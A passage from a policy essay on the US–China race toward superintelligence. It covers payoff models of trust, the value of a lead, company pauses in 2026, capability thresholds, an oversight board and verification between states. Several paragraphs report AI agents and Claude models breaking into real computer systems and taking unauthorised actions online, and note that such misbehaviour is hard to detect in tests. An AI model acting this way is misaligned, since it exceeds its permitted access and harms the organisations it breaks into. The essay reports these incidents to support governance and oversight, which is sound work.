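One of their examples shows how much the decision depends on an estimate of the rival. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of China building it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cares only about its own survival would build. If better intelligence cut the second figure to 5 per cent, that government would wait. If the true figure were 5 per cent but the project relied on a worst-case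 estimate of 20, it could therefore take a risk twice as large as the one it was trying to avoid.

### How much trust restraint needs

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each state races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

From these payoffs it is possible to work out how much trust a state needs. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. A state that holds back can expect 10*q*, while one that races can expect 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when

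10*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* > 1/9.

So each state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that the other is holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification can be far from perfect. The figure depends heavily on how bad the leaders think a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure.

A planner who always assumes the worst will put *q*, the probability that China holds back, below even the lower figure. An official who applied Groves's standard of proof to China might put *q* close to zero because nobody could prove that China was holding back. With *q* at 5 per cent, racing has the higher expected payoff, 1.05 against 0.5. If officials in Beijing reason the same way, both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by both holding back.

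This reasoning does not apply to leaders who want to dominate the world. A leader who preferred winning alone to mutual restraint would race whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman treat states as defensive because supporters of the race do, so their conclusion is much weaker for a state with other aims.

### What a winner would do next

Aschenbrenner hoped that if a national project gave the United States a long lead, the government could use part of it to work on safety and could negotiate with China from strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. The plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without inflicting more damage than the United States could bear. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they judge that the Trump administration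 has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

*'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what a country should do after it reaches AGI a year ahead of China. Its success would show China that AGI was possible, and China would start a crash programme of its own, much as the Soviet Union did after the American atomic bomb in 1945. The winner could sabotage the Chinese programme, threaten to bomb it, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth while China caught up. According to the essay, supporters of the race seldom say which of these they would choose. Until they do, reaching AGI first gives a project no reason to slow down.

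The leaders of a single project might therefore find it harder to stop racing than to start. The project would have been set up to win, and if winning only made the rival hurry to catch up, they could always argue that they needed to protect their lead.

### Which rival mattered in 2026

The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence about which competitor was hurrying them. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next capability level. In February, it changed this promise in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer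 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Even before the change, the policy let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, as Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025. Anthropic had revised the new version four times by 8 July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both statements are about rival developers, not rival countries. Those rivals could include a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, but the statements apply at least as well to OpenAI.

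OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer anyway. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported OpenAI's pause and new security measures in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI explained that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyberattack ability and so needed its strictest safeguards. Much of the work on them stayed paused until the company could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

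Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in setting up the test had connected the models to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

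According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause. OODA Loop reported that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted riskier reinforcement learning (training by reward) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. The company told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments where models train. Axios also reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

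The companies attributed these pauses to their own models and security, not to China. But the pauses are weak evidence that fear of China would not prevent a longer pause. The best measurements put Chinese models roughly four months or more behind, so the United States would not have lost its lead by pausing for a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. And continuing could have led to more break-ins, in which case the company responsible would probably have faced lawsuits and lost customers.

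The pauses show that companies in fierce competition can stop some of their training for a while without a merger. Anthropic wanted a longer-lasting arrangement and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which suggests that it did not expect companies to slow down for long on their own. It probably included "lawful" because competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law. A single project would avoid the need for such an agreement, but so would a government rule that bound all the companies.

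China came up much more in arguments about policy. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and list his administration among those who oppose regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. So in 2026 the companies mostly blamed other developers for their pace, while the government worried about China. A merger would end the rivalry between the companies and give the decisions to the people most concerned about China.

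### An independent estimate with recorded dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse wants an office separate from the project's builders to estimate China's progress by monitoring the power use of Chinese data centres, chip smuggling and the most important researchers. She thinks it could be part of the Defense Department. If that department also paid for the project, the office and the builders would report to the same Secretary of Defense. It would be better to put the office in an agency whose budget did not depend on the project's speed.

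Separating the people who estimate a rival's progress from those who run the project would not guarantee accurate estimates. The CIA had no missiles to fund in 1960, yet it still greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. There is also no reliable way yet to measure a lead in AI. Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead as an open research question.

Recording dissent helps only if somebody acts on it. The Army's 1960 footnote warned against overestimating Soviet missiles, but the highest forecasts survived for another year. The government could give dissent some force by requiring the project to draw up two schedules, one based on the main estimate and one on the most credible dissent. If a safety test appeared in only one schedule, officials would know that the decision to drop it depended on the disputed figure. But a dissent can also be more alarming than the main estimate,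 as the Air Force's was in 1961, and leaders who wanted to hurry could use it as an excuse.

Scientists inside the project need a way to object as well. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a system like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear reactors. A three-person panel there reviews an employee's technical objection. The panel should ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and someone else could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous. She intends the system for safety concerns, but it could also cover objections to the estimate of the rival. Rotblat had such an objection in 1944, and the security officers forbade him to discuss it.

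### Thresholds set before an alarm

Leaders who have just heard that a rival is close are badly placed to decide how much danger to accept. They could decide earlier, while calm, by listing the capabilities a model must not have and promising to stop if it develops any of them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such limits, along with lower thresholds at which staff must report a capability, so that leaders get a warning before they have to stop.

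She also proposes checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before staff use it inside the project, and before it gets access to more systems. At each one, the developers would have to argue, with evidence, that continuing was safe. She accepts that nobody can yet make a complete argument like this for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses would probably be necessary. Planning for no pauses would mean relying on either a scientific breakthrough or a weaker rule.

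Anthropic's experience shows how thresholds can fail. The company wrote its own promise to pause, so it could rewrite it when competitors did not make the same promise. A government could do the same after an alarming report about China. It would help if changing a limit took several months and needed the consent of a body outside the project, though an emergency law could override both requirements.

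Thresholds also fail if tests do not reveal what a model can or will do, because a project could then cross its own limit without anyone noticing. In a later account of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, to see whether a model breaks the rules. But it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to detect, and it expects some of its remedies to become harder to apply as models improve.

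### A board that can stop training

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian-led board of experts to enforce limits on the project. The board could block the training of a larger model and the use of a finished one for research. The most dangerous steps would need more than a simple majority. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two members could stop the project from taking such a step.

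The board could not respond fast enough to every danger, so any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run at once. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the board. The President could also order a stop. Someone might abuse the staff's power to halt training in order to sabotage the project, but a false alarm would delay training by only about an hour unless senior staff extended the halt.

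The board's weakest point is that its members would hear about China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge only whether a model is technically safe and to leave strategy to others. She concedes that worry about keeping up with adversaries could still affect how much risk members accept, perhaps without their realising it. Suppose they think a training run carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. They might refuse it if they believe China is a year behind, but approve it if they hear that China has caught up. If that report is false, the board will have failed in the case it was meant to guard against. It could reduce this danger by voting on the risk before receiving any estimate of China's progress.

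Appointments are another weakness, because a president who wanted speed could choose members who wanted it too. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a board that oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons sites. The Senate must approve its members, and no more than three can come from one party. The party limit prevents one party from filling the board, but in a race with China both parties might want to hurry. Many of the best-qualified experts might also be working for the project already.

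### Checking what the rival is doing

All these safeguards work inside one country. Removing the reason for racing would also require verification between states, which the talks between Washington and Beijing do not yet provide.

Arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general. Building it would require the largest data centres, which other countries can see from outside, and the civilian economy would not yet depend on it. A government could also keep its military computers away from the buildings where it trained frontier models, so that inspectors would learn little about its forces.

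Hastings-Woodhouse thinks limits on AI would be harder to verify than nuclear limits. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched uranium, but a computer carries no physical trace of having trained a forbidden model. She suggests building controls into AI chips to block prohibited work. By one estimate she cites, 18 months of concerted effort could produce a convincing prototype, though putting such controls into use could take several years. A government that expected to need this technology would have to start funding it long before any agreement. Rivals have worked together on such tools before, as in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of detecting underground nuclear explosions while both were still building weapons.

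Verification could also become harder with time. Katzke and Futerman admit that it would be less reliable if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Inspectors who watched only data centres would also miss a finished model that spies had stolen. A government would then need other evidence, such as reports from whistleblowers, and would have to accept some doubt.

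Sharing methods of keeping AI under control would help even if both governments misjudged each other, and each has a reason to do so because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this with permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient might also make it more useful and help a rival move faster, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A national project would have to decide which methods it could safely share, and officials who believed the rival was close behind would be the most reluctant to share any.
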